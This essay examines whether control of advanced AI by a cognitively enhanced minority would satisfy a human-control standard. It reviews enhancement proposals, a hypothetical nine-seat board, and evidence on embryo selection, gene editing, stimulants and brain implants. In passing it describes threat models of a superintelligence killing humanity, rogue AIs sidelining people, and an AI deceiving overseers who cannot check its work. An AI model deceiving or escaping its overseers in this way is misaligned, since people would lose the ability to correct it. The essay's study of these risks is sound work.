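# Does control of AI by a cognitively enhanced minority count as human control?

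## The proposal to enhance people so that they can control AI

Cognitive enhancement is a genetic, drug or neural intervention that raises a person's mental ability above what it would otherwise have been. Philosophers discuss it mainly as an ethical question about medicine, parenthood and fairness. Some writers on the dangers of advanced AI propose using it to make some people smarter before AI companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. They expect companies to build it, and they doubt that people of present ability could make it safe.

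If only a few people received the enhancement, they might end up setting AI's goals and limits and being able to correct or stop it, while everyone else lost influence. Anyone who wants humans to stay in control of AI then has to decide whether control by those few is what they want.

### Halt AI, enhance researchers, then solve alignment

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with current methods would kill everybody. Their fullest statement of the proposal is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website. It starts from the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem has a solution, but worry that researchers cannot tell a real solution from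 one that merely convinces them. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners believed they were learning to turn lead into gold and could not see that they were not. An alchemist's mistake did little harm, but a mistake with the first superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

Many AI researchers hope that AI itself will solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best humans can't would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that humans couldn't check whether its solution was safe. They want the extra intelligence to come from people instead, because human motives are familiar. They suggest that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, correct for confirmation bias, and come to expect an idea to work only when it does.

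Einstein arrived at general relativity with very little evidence, long before satellite clocks would have made the theory hard to deny. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from his example that a person can sometimes solve a hard problem before the wrong answers have failed in practice. Such people clearly exist. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite no measurement for the conjecture that a further increase in ability would bring reliable self-knowledge, and Einstein himself spent decades on a unified field theory without success.

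The proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares begins with governments shutting down frontier AI development, because enhanced researchers could not win a race against companies building unaligned systems. They imagine many such researchers working for years or decades. They call the prospects of enhancement very uncertain but describe it as the most promising of several options that humanity should pursue during a halt.

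McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, had already given a related reason for delay. He put the chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence created that year at about 50% and guessed that each further year of alignment research would reduce it by about one percentage point, so he arrived at about fifty years of work. He accepted that enhanced people would speed up both building AI and making it safe. He expected safety to gain more, because trial and error may be enough to build a superintelligence, whereas aligning one requires foresight and mathematical skill. He presents his percentages as guesses, but this claimed difference between building and aligning AI does not depend on them, and every version of the proposal needs it. McAleese also warned that if AI progress is fast, the first enhanced researchers will probably arrive after the first superintelligence.

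Yudkowsky and Soares think the enhanced researchers could be trusted because humans come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else, and other people could still follow that person's reasoning, whereas an AI that sounds human might have entirely inhuman motives. The researchers would need only enough ability to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

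This is a claim about human beings in general, and it does not guarantee that any particular team will behave well. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that any group has trouble keeping its members to its purpose, and that this matters far more when the group's job is to create a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic before they start, their enhancement goes slowly, and they work inside a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

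The condition of visible altruism means that unenhanced people judge character while they still can, though it is unclear how well they would do so. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a shorter page from If Anyone Builds It, claims only that humans seem to have a chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why enhancement should be slow, though the likely reason is that a gradual change gives other people time to notice if someone's motives shift. They also do not name anyone who would appoint the institution's members or could close it down. They grant that people may reasonably fear a power grab, and reply that this danger is more tractable than that of an inscrutable machine. That is a good reply if the alternative is extinction, but it does not settle whether the result would be human control.

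Strictly speaking, enhanced people would be researchers under the proposal, and researchers need not govern anybody. But unless an outside body decides which goals a superintelligence is aligned to and who may switch it off, the people who build it must decide. Alignment researchers can therefore end up in control without anyone having planned it.

### Benson-Tilsen's case and the reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the genetic route, prefers the phrase "human intelligence amplification" because he thinks "enhancement" presumes a notion of what makes a person better. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published under the name tsvibt, he asks whether more intelligence would raise or lower the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, wipes out humanity. His first reason for thinking it would lower the risk is that Yudkowsky thinks so. His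 case is therefore less independent of Yudkowsky's than it looks, and has to be judged on the arguments that follow.

The shortest argument for the proposal uses a test from moral philosophy. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, asked why so many people would oppose a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. They suspected status quo bias, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way. To check for it, they ask anyone who objects to increasing some quantity whether decreasing it would be better. Someone who rejects both is claiming that the present level is the best one, or close to it, and needs to explain why it would be. Benson-Tilsen applies this test to extinction risk, arguing that making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so raising it would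 probably help.

He says that this is not a proof. Someone who believes that clever people bring dangerous AI closer may answer that a less intelligent humanity would be safer because it would build AGI later or never, and the test would then not show status quo bias in their view. Bostrom and Ord knew that objectors could sometimes meet the challenge. The LessWrong wiki's entry *reversal test* quotes their warning that the test does not show every preference for the status quo to be unjustified. Steve Clarke, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), argues that they overlooked one way of meeting the challenge and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed.

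The reversal test has a further limit when only a minority is enhanced. It deals with one quantity at a time, and the quantity Benson-Tilsen considers is how intelligent people are in general. Enhancing one person in fifty would barely raise the average but would greatly widen the gap between people. Someone who objects to the wider gap can also agree that a narrower one would be better than today's, so the test reveals no bias toward the present gap in their objection.

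Benson-Tilsen's other arguments are more substantial. He argues that good outcomes take more knowledge to achieve than bad ones, as surgery takes more knowledge than merely cutting someone. People also get only one attempt at AGI, because they cannot learn from a fatal failure, so they have to work out the answer in advance. For both reasons, he thinks extra intelligence should help people trying to prevent a disaster more than people who might cause one. This is McAleese's asymmetry, with reasons given for it. Benson-Tilsen adds that a more prosperous society, with millions of gifted people already curing its diseases, would have less motive to gamble on AGI. Leaders of AI companies who understood the danger better might also stop building it, although he concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

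His argument about who gets the technology is the most relevant to control. He writes that large moral majorities usually keep people who break moral norms in check. If only a few people have access to a technology that gives great power, they can escape that check, and the minority "might start morally deviating" even if it began with decent motives. His case for enhancement therefore depends on wide access. In *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wants genetic enhancement to be inexpensive, legal and open to anyone, and hopes that a liberal and diverse democracy will develop it first. He treats a pause in AI development as the top priority, with enhancement as the way out of it. One commenter replied that the advocates of a technology do not get to decide how society uses it. Another feared "unaligned" humans of superhuman intelligence as much as unaligned machines,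 because emotion and tribal loyalty drive people too.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on choosing a group carefully and surrounding it with good institutions, while Benson-Tilsen relies on numbers large enough for a majority to police everyone, including the enhanced. A country could easily end up with neither safeguard.

### What a human-control standard asks

Enhancement is a means of controlling AI, so we need a human-control standard to judge what it achieves. An AI transition, the passage into a world where AI does much of the most important thinking, meets such a standard only if humans keep the final say over AI and over the future. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and some 900 other people, contains a short standard: "Humanity must remain in control." It requires that humans have both the authority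 and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override what AI systems do.

Supporters of such a standard often treat survival together with human control as the least that success requires. Survival alone seems too little, because humans could survive and still be sidelined. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, wants to avoid a future in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. Demanding much more than survival and control seems premature, because people disagree about what a just or flourishing future would be, and if they keep control they can go on arguing and change course. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the Substack *Working Through AI*, argues for keeping humans permanently able to redirect AI rather than settling the right values once and for all, since people who later discover a perfect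 set of values can still adopt it.

Not everyone accepts the standard. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI as a loss of control, and he thinks some kinds of human control over AI could be unjust, particularly if the AI systems have interests of their own. By his definitions, a totalitarian regime could have solved the alignment problem, and he grants that such a regime could have access to all the main benefits of superintelligence and use them badly.

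Enhancement is relevant to the declaration's word "capacity". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human intervention protects people only when those responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity; a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. If a system becomes too complex for any living person to evaluate, its developers can refrain from building it, find another way for people to check it, or produce people who understand it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In *What Success Might Look Like*, an unenhanced chief executive named Alice directs a superintelligence whose work she cannot follow. She judges its results at a level she understands, while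 a rival company's AIs inspect its plans. By the essay's own account, no human in the story could catch an AI set on deceiving them, and the essay assumes that somebody has already solved the technical side of alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to solve that technical problem.

None of this settles who "human" refers to. The recruitment page for enhancement research promises tools with which "we" could solve alignment "ourselves", without distinguishing the enhanced few from everybody else. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* puts humanity in charge, but its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity, so some signatories might not accept an enhanced controller as human in the sense they meant. In the campaign's March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 80% favored keeping humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% favored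 fast and lightly regulated development, but neither option specified which humans. Carlsmith is more explicit. He counts even a detailed computer emulation of a human brain as human because it would inherit human motives, though he notes that people would rightly ask more of it before trusting it as its abilities grew.

Both the number of people in control and their nature are open questions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. On this account, control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level, so one group can have control in a situation where another has lost it. "Humans control AI" can therefore be true of a committee but false of the rest of the country.

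### The nine-seat board

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 200,000 have had a substantial cognitive enhancement (enhanced persons) and 9.8 million have not (unenhanced persons). A board of nine steers the country's most capable AI, and six of its members are enhanced.

Enhanced people make up 2% of adults and hold two thirds of the seats. There is one enhanced member for about every 33,000 enhanced adults and one unenhanced member for about every 3.3 million unenhanced adults, so the enhanced have 98 times the representation relative to their numbers. If the board decides by simple majority, the six enhanced members can pass any motion without the other three, even if one of the six votes against it, while the three unenhanced members need at least two enhanced votes to pass anything. These figures don't show how the members got their seats, whether the public can remove them,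 or whether the six vote together.

To judge the board against a human-control standard, the reader can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. How far does the ability of the six exceed that of other people, and how soon could such a difference arise?
2. Are the six human in the sense that the standard requires?
3. Do the members decide what the AI does, or do they approve decisions that the AI has in effect already made?
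4. If the members do decide, is control by nine people, or by six of them, control by humanity?
5. Does greater ability give the six a right to decide for the other 9.8 million?
6. By what steps would unenhanced persons lose their influence, and could they win it back?
7. Which protections, such as wider access to enhancement or a public power to dismiss the board, would change the answer?

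## How far enhancement could separate people, and how soon

Six members of the nine-seat board have had a cognitive enhancement. They might be slightly quicker than the other three, or so far ahead that nobody else could follow their reasoning. The size of the gap depends on the method of enhancement. For each method, the judge needs to know how much ability it adds, whether it is reversible, whether children inherit it, what it costs and who can get it.

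### Choosing embryos by polygenic score

Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have their embryos genetically tested to help choose which to transfer to the womb. For a disease caused by a fault in one gene, such as cystic fibrosis, the test looks for that fault. Clinics have offered such tests since the 1990s, according to nayafia in *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)*.

Intelligence has no comparable gene. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, so researchers combine them into a polygenic score. They count the relevant variants in a person's DNA and weight each one by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a study of hundreds of thousands of people. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that such scores can account for up to 18% of cognitive and educational differences between people.

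That percentage overstates how well a score can distinguish embryos. Most of the studies behind it compare unrelated people, who grew up in different homes. Parents who carry many favourable variants also tend to have more education and money, so a score predicts a child's ability partly by predicting the child's home. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only the part of the prediction that still distinguishes siblings helps the couple choose.

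Siblings also have less varied scores than strangers do. Their scores have half the variance found in the whole population, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 0.707 times as large. On the IQ scale, one standard deviation of ability is 15 points. The average gain from transferring the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one is therefore:

expected gain in IQ points = m × r × 0.707 × 15

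Here m is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The number r is the within-family correlation, or more exactly the difference in ability, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in score between two siblings.

The best-documented current genetic predictor of cognitive ability comes from Herasight, an embryo-screening company. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its employees tested the predictor on people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, including 4,642 pairs of siblings. It accounted for 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among people in general. Between siblings, its correlation with test results was 0.355. The test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes,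 so luck affects the result, and this random error makes any predictor look weaker than it is. To correct for it, the Herasight team divided 0.355 by the square root of the test's reliability (0.607), which gives 0.456.

With that figure, the formula gives 1.54 × 0.456 × 0.707 × 15, or about 7.4 IQ points, for ten embryos and 5.6 for five. The table shows the same formula's results for an older score and a competing company's score.

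| Predictor | r | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 score | 0.21 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Herasight, before correction for test error | 0.355 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Herasight, after correction | 0.456 | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Nucleus, after correction | 0.44 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |

The 2019 score comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019). It accounted for 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, and the table assumes the same correlation between siblings. Karavani and colleagues simulated the embryos of 500 randomly matched couples and found average gains of about 2.5 IQ points from five embryos and 3 from ten. They also predicted that quadrupling the share of variance would double the gain. Herasight's score accounts for nearly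 four times as much variance, and the gain has roughly doubled.

Nucleus Genomics advertises a larger number. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 claim that its model can "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". This is the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without a test, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the benefit is half as large, about 7 points according to the company's own whitepaper.

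There are good reasons to think even 7 points is optimistic. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a sceptic of such predictions, calculates that selecting among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this type would gain about 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected result is just below that ceiling and its corrected result is above it, so the dispute seems to be largely about whether to correct for test error. The correction is reasonable if parents care about a child's underlying ability, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of how unreliable the test was. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), who also compared siblings, found that scores lost more of their predictive power within families than Herasight's did. If Herasight's score were only half as strong between siblings as across the population, selecting among ten embryos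 would gain about 4 points.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter by recalculating the score, because Herasight keeps its weights secret. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying its service can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening of embryos at all.

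The gain is also an average, and the result for one child is far less certain. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average ability choosing among ten embryos using a genetic score that accounts for 15% of the variance in IQ, close to what Herasight reports. They expected the chosen child to have an IQ of about 106, with a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

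Nobody has tested these predictions on adults who were selected as embryos, because no such adults exist. Companies have sold polygenic screening only since 2019, so the oldest children born after it are still in primary school. Clinics do not offer it as standard care, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review.

Embryo screening is expensive for a family but not for a state. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes a patient who paid about $10,000 for Nucleus's service. At that price, screening for the 200,000 enhanced adults in the hypothetical country would have cost $2 billion, plus the much larger cost of IVF. Even if a government paid for everyone's screening, some groups would gain more than others, because researchers built Herasight's score from people of European ancestry.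 In American children, the score kept about 89% of its effect among Hispanic children, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the last group was small.

No one can reverse the selection of an embryo. A person selected as an embryo who has children with an unselected partner would pass on about half of the genetic advantage on average, so it would fade over a few generations of such pairings. It would persist if selected people mostly had children with one another, and grow if they also screened their own embryos.

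Choosing an embryo does not make anyone cleverer than they would otherwise have been, because a different choice would have produced a different person. This matters in some ethical arguments about harm to the child, but it makes little difference to a judgement about control, since the country would still contain one group that is more able on average than the other.

### What a few points would mean for the board

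Suppose that each of the 200,000 enhanced adults had been the top-scoring of ten embryos, that they gained 7.4 IQ points on average, and that the enhanced and unenhanced groups were otherwise alike. A randomly chosen enhanced adult would then have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen unenhanced adult about 64% of the time. A difference of that size would be hard to notice in conversation.

Differences between group averages matter more at the top of the range, where the country might look for board members. About one unenhanced person in 740 has an IQ above 145. Under the same assumptions, about one enhanced person in 160 would, more than four times the rate. But there are 49 times as many unenhanced people, so around 13,000 of them would score above 145, compared with about 1,200 enhanced people. If the country filled its nine seats at random from everyone above 145, enhanced people would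 get less than one seat on average.

So ability alone could not explain the six seats. Something else would have put enhanced people there, such as wealthy parents, a rule that reserved seats for them, or an exaggerated belief in what the enhancement had done. People who justify such a board by its members' superior minds would be relying on a difference that the technology had not produced.

Enhanced people would need to have gained about 28 IQ points on average to make up two thirds of everyone above 145. Choosing among embryos with current genetic scores falls far short of that, because each additional embryo adds less than the last. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain, to roughly 16 points, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five embryos. Twin studies suggest that genes account for 60% to 80% of the variation in adult IQ. Even a perfect score, capturing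 all of that genetic variation, would raise the gain from ten embryos to between 13 and 15 points. Reaching 28 would take both a perfect score and about a thousand embryos.

### Editing embryos and the stronger genetic methods

Editing embryos could in principle produce a larger gap than choosing among them, because it isn't limited to the variants that two parents pass on. In June 2026, researchers led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a study of base editing in early human embryos. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. When Egli's team used CRISPR, an older method that cuts both strands, in 2020, the embryos often lost long stretches of DNA or a whole chromosome. Hurt (2026) reports in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* that the team found no such damage this time, and that the embryos survived much longer once the team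 delivered the editor as a protein instead of as messenger RNA.

The experiment targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control a form of haemoglobin. Brown (2026) notes in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* that in many embryos the edit reached some cells but not others. The researchers described clinical use as premature.

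Intelligence would be much harder to edit than cholesterol. If 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects accounted for 35% of the variation in ability, changing one copy of one variant would add about an eighth of an IQ point, and a gain of 28 points would take more than 200 correct edits. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference, because many of those in a polygenic score are only located near the ones that do. Brown therefore calls a race of engineered superior children more of a science-fiction trope than a possible future of this technology. That is a fair description of today's editing, but it does not rule out reaching that future by combining editing with other methods.

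Benson-Tilsen expects scientists to learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, and to combine the best chromosomes from many cells over repeated rounds of selection, with editing as an additional tool. He thinks this could move several traits by several standard deviations, which for intelligence would mean 30 IQ points or more. His main reason is that billions of living people already provide the evidence about which genes matter, so the remaining work is mostly in stem cell biology.

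A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's posts objected that researchers have measured only small effects within the normal range, and that nobody knows whether thousands of them would still add up without side effects in a person who carried almost all the favourable variants. Finding out would take decades. Benson-Tilsen also expects safety to impose a limit, because pushing any trait too far probably causes health problems. No experiment has yet tested either expectation in people, so an inherited gap large enough to explain the board's six seats remains hypothetical.

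The law is also an obstacle. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, where two companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, hope to use editing against inherited disease. In China, He Jiankui spent three years in prison after announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

Editing before birth would be permanent, and the person's descendants could inherit the changes, including any mistakes. Its price is unknown. Ellen Wright Clayton, a physician and lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt that the United States will not spend $2 million to $4 million a person to cure everyone with diseases such as sickle cell, and she expects only the wealthy to get such treatments. If only the wealthy get cures for serious illness, the same would probably be true of intelligence enhancement,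 unless governments paid for it.

### Drugs for healthy adults

Adults can already take drugs that supposedly make them think better. The two best-studied are methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy. In a 2020 series of meta-analyses, Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies comparing these drugs or dextroamphetamine, another stimulant, with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. The researchers found that methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, but they found no effect for dextroamphetamine.

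On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but these studies did not measure IQ. Methylphenidate mostly improved recall and sustained attention, each by a little over 0.4 standard deviations, and the ability to resist an automatic response. Modafinil improved only the ability to update information held in memory. The studies tested people in the hours after they took the drug, so they provide little evidence about months of use.

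Steering an AI involves harder thinking than these tests require. Bowman and colleagues tried to test something closer to it in *Not so smart?*, a 2023 double-blind trial in which 40 healthy adults took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate occasions. The participants then worked on the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of items, so a good strategy matters more than concentration.

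On the drugs, participants spent more time on each problem and tried more combinations, but the value of the items they chose fell. Their chance of finding the best answer, about 50%, did not change significantly. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate, apparently because their search became more random. The trial was small and tested single doses on one kind of puzzle, but it gives a reason to doubt that a drug which increases effort also improves judgement, especially in people who already think well.

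The effects of a dose wear off within hours or a day, and children do not inherit them. Both drugs are available as cheap generics, although many countries require a prescription. A small group would struggle to keep an advantage through them, since others could take the same drugs.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into signals for a machine. Some read the activity from outside the skull, and others use electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe the main uses as therapeutic. People with paralysis have used the devices to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs.

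Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis could communicate through implanted electrodes, with software that correctly identified about 97% of his intended words. The implant restored his ability to express his thoughts but did not improve his thinking.

Work on memory comes closer to enhancement. In a 2018 study, Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded the patterns of activity that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with similar patterns. The patients' performance on memory tests improved by more than a third over their own baseline. But many people with epilepsy have impaired memory, and the improvement may not carry over to people whose memory works well. Neither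 study tested whether an implant would improve reasoning in healthy people.

Erler and Müller point out that some consumer devices promise more than they deliver. BrainCo, for example, sold a headband that supposedly measured students' attention so that training could improve it, but researchers have questioned both the measurements and the benefit. Elon Musk has said that implants might eventually give people superhuman intelligence, though Erler and Müller note that he has not made clear how. An implant could perhaps connect someone to a powerful AI, but it would then be unclear whether the better thinking was the person's or the AI's.

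Implants carry risks of infection, bleeding and brain damage, which patients with paralysis may reasonably accept but healthy people may not. Surgeons can switch off or remove many devices, though scarring may remain. Users' children would not inherit any effect. For now, the people who get experimental implants are seriously ill patients in trials, so there is no enhanced elite of implant users.

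### Whether enhanced adults could arrive in time

The genetic methods have the most room to improve but also the longest delay. Parents who chose an embryo in 2027 would have an adult child in about 2045, however much they spent, and that child would probably not be an experienced researcher until about 2055.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so the chance that an enhanced generation would come too late depends heavily on which forecast one accepts. A simple model shows this by assuming that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. Benson-Tilsen uses yearly chances of 10% and 5% as illustrations, and the last row of the table adds a slower forecast, in which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

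| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI by about | Chance of no AGI by 2045 | Chance of no AGI by 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 15% | 5% |
| 5% | 2040 | 40% | 24% |
| 3% | 2050 | 58% | 43% |

Even under the slowest of these forecasts, AGI would more likely than not arrive before children selected as embryos in 2027 had become experienced researchers. Benson-Tilsen's stronger methods do not exist yet, and an embryo selected with their help in 2037 would not become an adult until about 2055.

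Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be very confident that it will. In his view, current AI systems owe most of their skills to the enormous amount of human writing they have copied, and they still learn new things much less efficiently than people do. One commenter countered that AI companies can already train models on newly invented tasks, giving them skills that no human text contains. If so, the supply of human writing does not firmly limit how soon AGI could arrive.

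His second argument does not require AGI to be far away. Suppose that enhanced people would eventually make humanity safe, and that an early start could let them do so in 40 years instead of 50. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is about a 5% chance that it would arrive during those ten years, and the early start would then prevent the disaster. If the yearly chance is 10%, the benefit is still about 1%. He considers a reduction of one percentage point well worth having when the danger is to everyone alive.

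The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the assumption that enhanced people would solve the problem once they grew up and would not make it worse in the meantime. His claim is also modest. A 1% reduction in extinction risk may justify research on enhancement, but it is no reason to expect that enhanced people will be in charge of AI when the decisive choices are made.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed, but he doubts that a smaller effort would be faster than the genetic route. Researchers have no large body of natural evidence on how to improve an adult brain. Each experiment might take a year to yield one result from one volunteer, and adult brains are much less flexible than children's. He thinks enhancing adults would probably take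 decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose to deal with the delay by halting AI development first. If the halt began in 2027, it would have to last until about 2055 for the first chosen children to contribute as experienced researchers, and those children would probably have gained only a few IQ points. Waiting for Benson-Tilsen's stronger methods would make the halt longer. Without a halt, the only enhanced people who could sit on the nine-seat board before the mid-2040s would be adults who had taken drugs or received implants, and neither method is known to put people far above the board's other three members.

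## Whether enhanced people are still human for this purpose

Anyone applying a human-control standard to the nine-seat board has to decide whether its six enhanced members count as human. People enhanced with today's methods clearly do. The answer becomes less clear as the changes to a person grow, because definitions of "human" that all include ordinary people start to give different results.

Four imaginary adults show where this happens. The stimulant user takes methylphenidate on working days. The selected adult was the highest-scoring of her parents' ten embryos, which gave her perhaps 7 extra IQ points. The heavily edited man had 800 letters of his DNA changed before birth. If each change added an eighth of a point, he gained 100 points and might have an IQ of about 200. On a bell curve, fewer than one in 70 billion unenhanced people would score that high, and only about 8 billion people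 are alive. The implant user has a brain device that adjusts her moods and exchanges information with AI software. Nobody like the edited man or the implant user exists yet.

### Four criteria for being human

The simplest criterion is species and descent. A human is a member of *Homo sapiens*, which in practice means a child of human parents. All four adults meet this criterion. The edited man meets it easily, because any two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA, and at 800 of those places his editors gave him a letter that many other people carry. He could have children with an unedited partner. Someone who could have children only with similarly altered people would be a harder case.

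Defining "human" by species clearly separates people from AI systems, which is most of what campaigners for human control want from the word. The species criterion is much less useful for deciding how much someone matters. Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, rejects species membership as an unjustifiable basis for moral status. The philosopher Ron Sandler agrees in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, basing status on an individual's capacities and relationships. Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice", arguing that a preference for one's own species is defensible and quite different from racism.

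A second way to define humans is by the normal range of human abilities. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, calls an enhancement radical if it takes an ability far outside what is typical of the species. Nick Bostrom sets the limit higher. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. These capacities are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. By this definition, someone as intelligent as John von Neumann would be far from typical but not posthuman, because people can be born with that much ability.

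The stimulant user and the selected adult are well within the range, and the selected adult has a genome that her parents might have produced anyway. The edited man is posthuman if his gains are as large as supposed. The implant user is posthuman only if the software's abilities count as hers; otherwise she is an ordinary person with an unusually convenient tool. Bostrom's definition gives some odd results when used to judge control. Someone who stayed vigorous for 300 years would be posthuman without being any cleverer than her neighbours, though she could hold power for much longer. The definition does not depend on ancestry, so a posthuman can still belong to the human species.

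Philosophers often care less about species or ability than about personhood. In the Kantian tradition, a person can act on reasons, hold others accountable and answer for their own conduct. In the Lockean tradition, a person is a rational and self-conscious being who knows that their interests continue over time. All four adults are persons on either account. But personhood is not limited to humans. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar imagines engineers giving a sheep the mental powers of a human person, and says that the sheep should then have a person's moral protections. A sufficiently capable AI might be a person too, so AI systems ruling without human involvement could satisfy a standard that required only that persons stay in control.

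The remaining criterion is shared values and mutual understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on something like it when they call humans "pre-aligned", but they have only modest enhancements in mind. Bostrom suggests in *Transhumanist Values* that unenhanced people may be unable to form a realistic idea of what radically enhanced people think and care about, much as chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophies. Understanding could also be one-sided, since the edited man might understand his unenhanced neighbours perfectly well while they had no idea why he did what he did.

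Values can change without any increase in ability. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, imagines a ruthless businessman who suppresses his altruistic feelings with a drug or device to become more efficient. Douglas also thinks people whose capacities had become very different from everyone else's might lose empathy with the unenhanced. Existing implants affect feelings to some extent. Gray describes a long-term heroin user whose cravings rose and fell as doctors changed the settings of electrodes in the patient's brain. The implant user could therefore have an IQ of 100 and still fail the criterion of shared values if she had turned down her sympathy for other people.

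This criterion is too strict as a definition of "human". A murderer without remorse is human, and so is a mathematician whose proofs almost nobody can follow. The criterion is more useful for judging whether people can trust and check whoever holds power over them.

| Criterion | Stimulant user | Selected adult | Heavily edited man | Implant user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species and descent | Human | Human | Human | Human |
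| Normal range of ability | Within it | Within it | Outside it | Depends on whether the software's ability is hers |
| Personhood | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Shared values and understanding | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on how the device changes her feelings |

The criteria give different results only for the edited man and the implant user. If the six enhanced board members had taken stimulants or come from selected embryos, no reasonable definition of "human" would exclude them.

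### What gradual change does to the boundary

Small differences could add up to large ones. Suppose a family screened its embryos in every generation, gained 7 points each time, and had children only with people from families that did the same. After fourteen generations, or about 400 years, its members would be almost as far ahead as the edited man. A constant gain is a generous assumption, but a smaller one would only make the process slower. Each child would differ from her parents by no more than children often do now, and nobody could name the generation in which the family left the human range.

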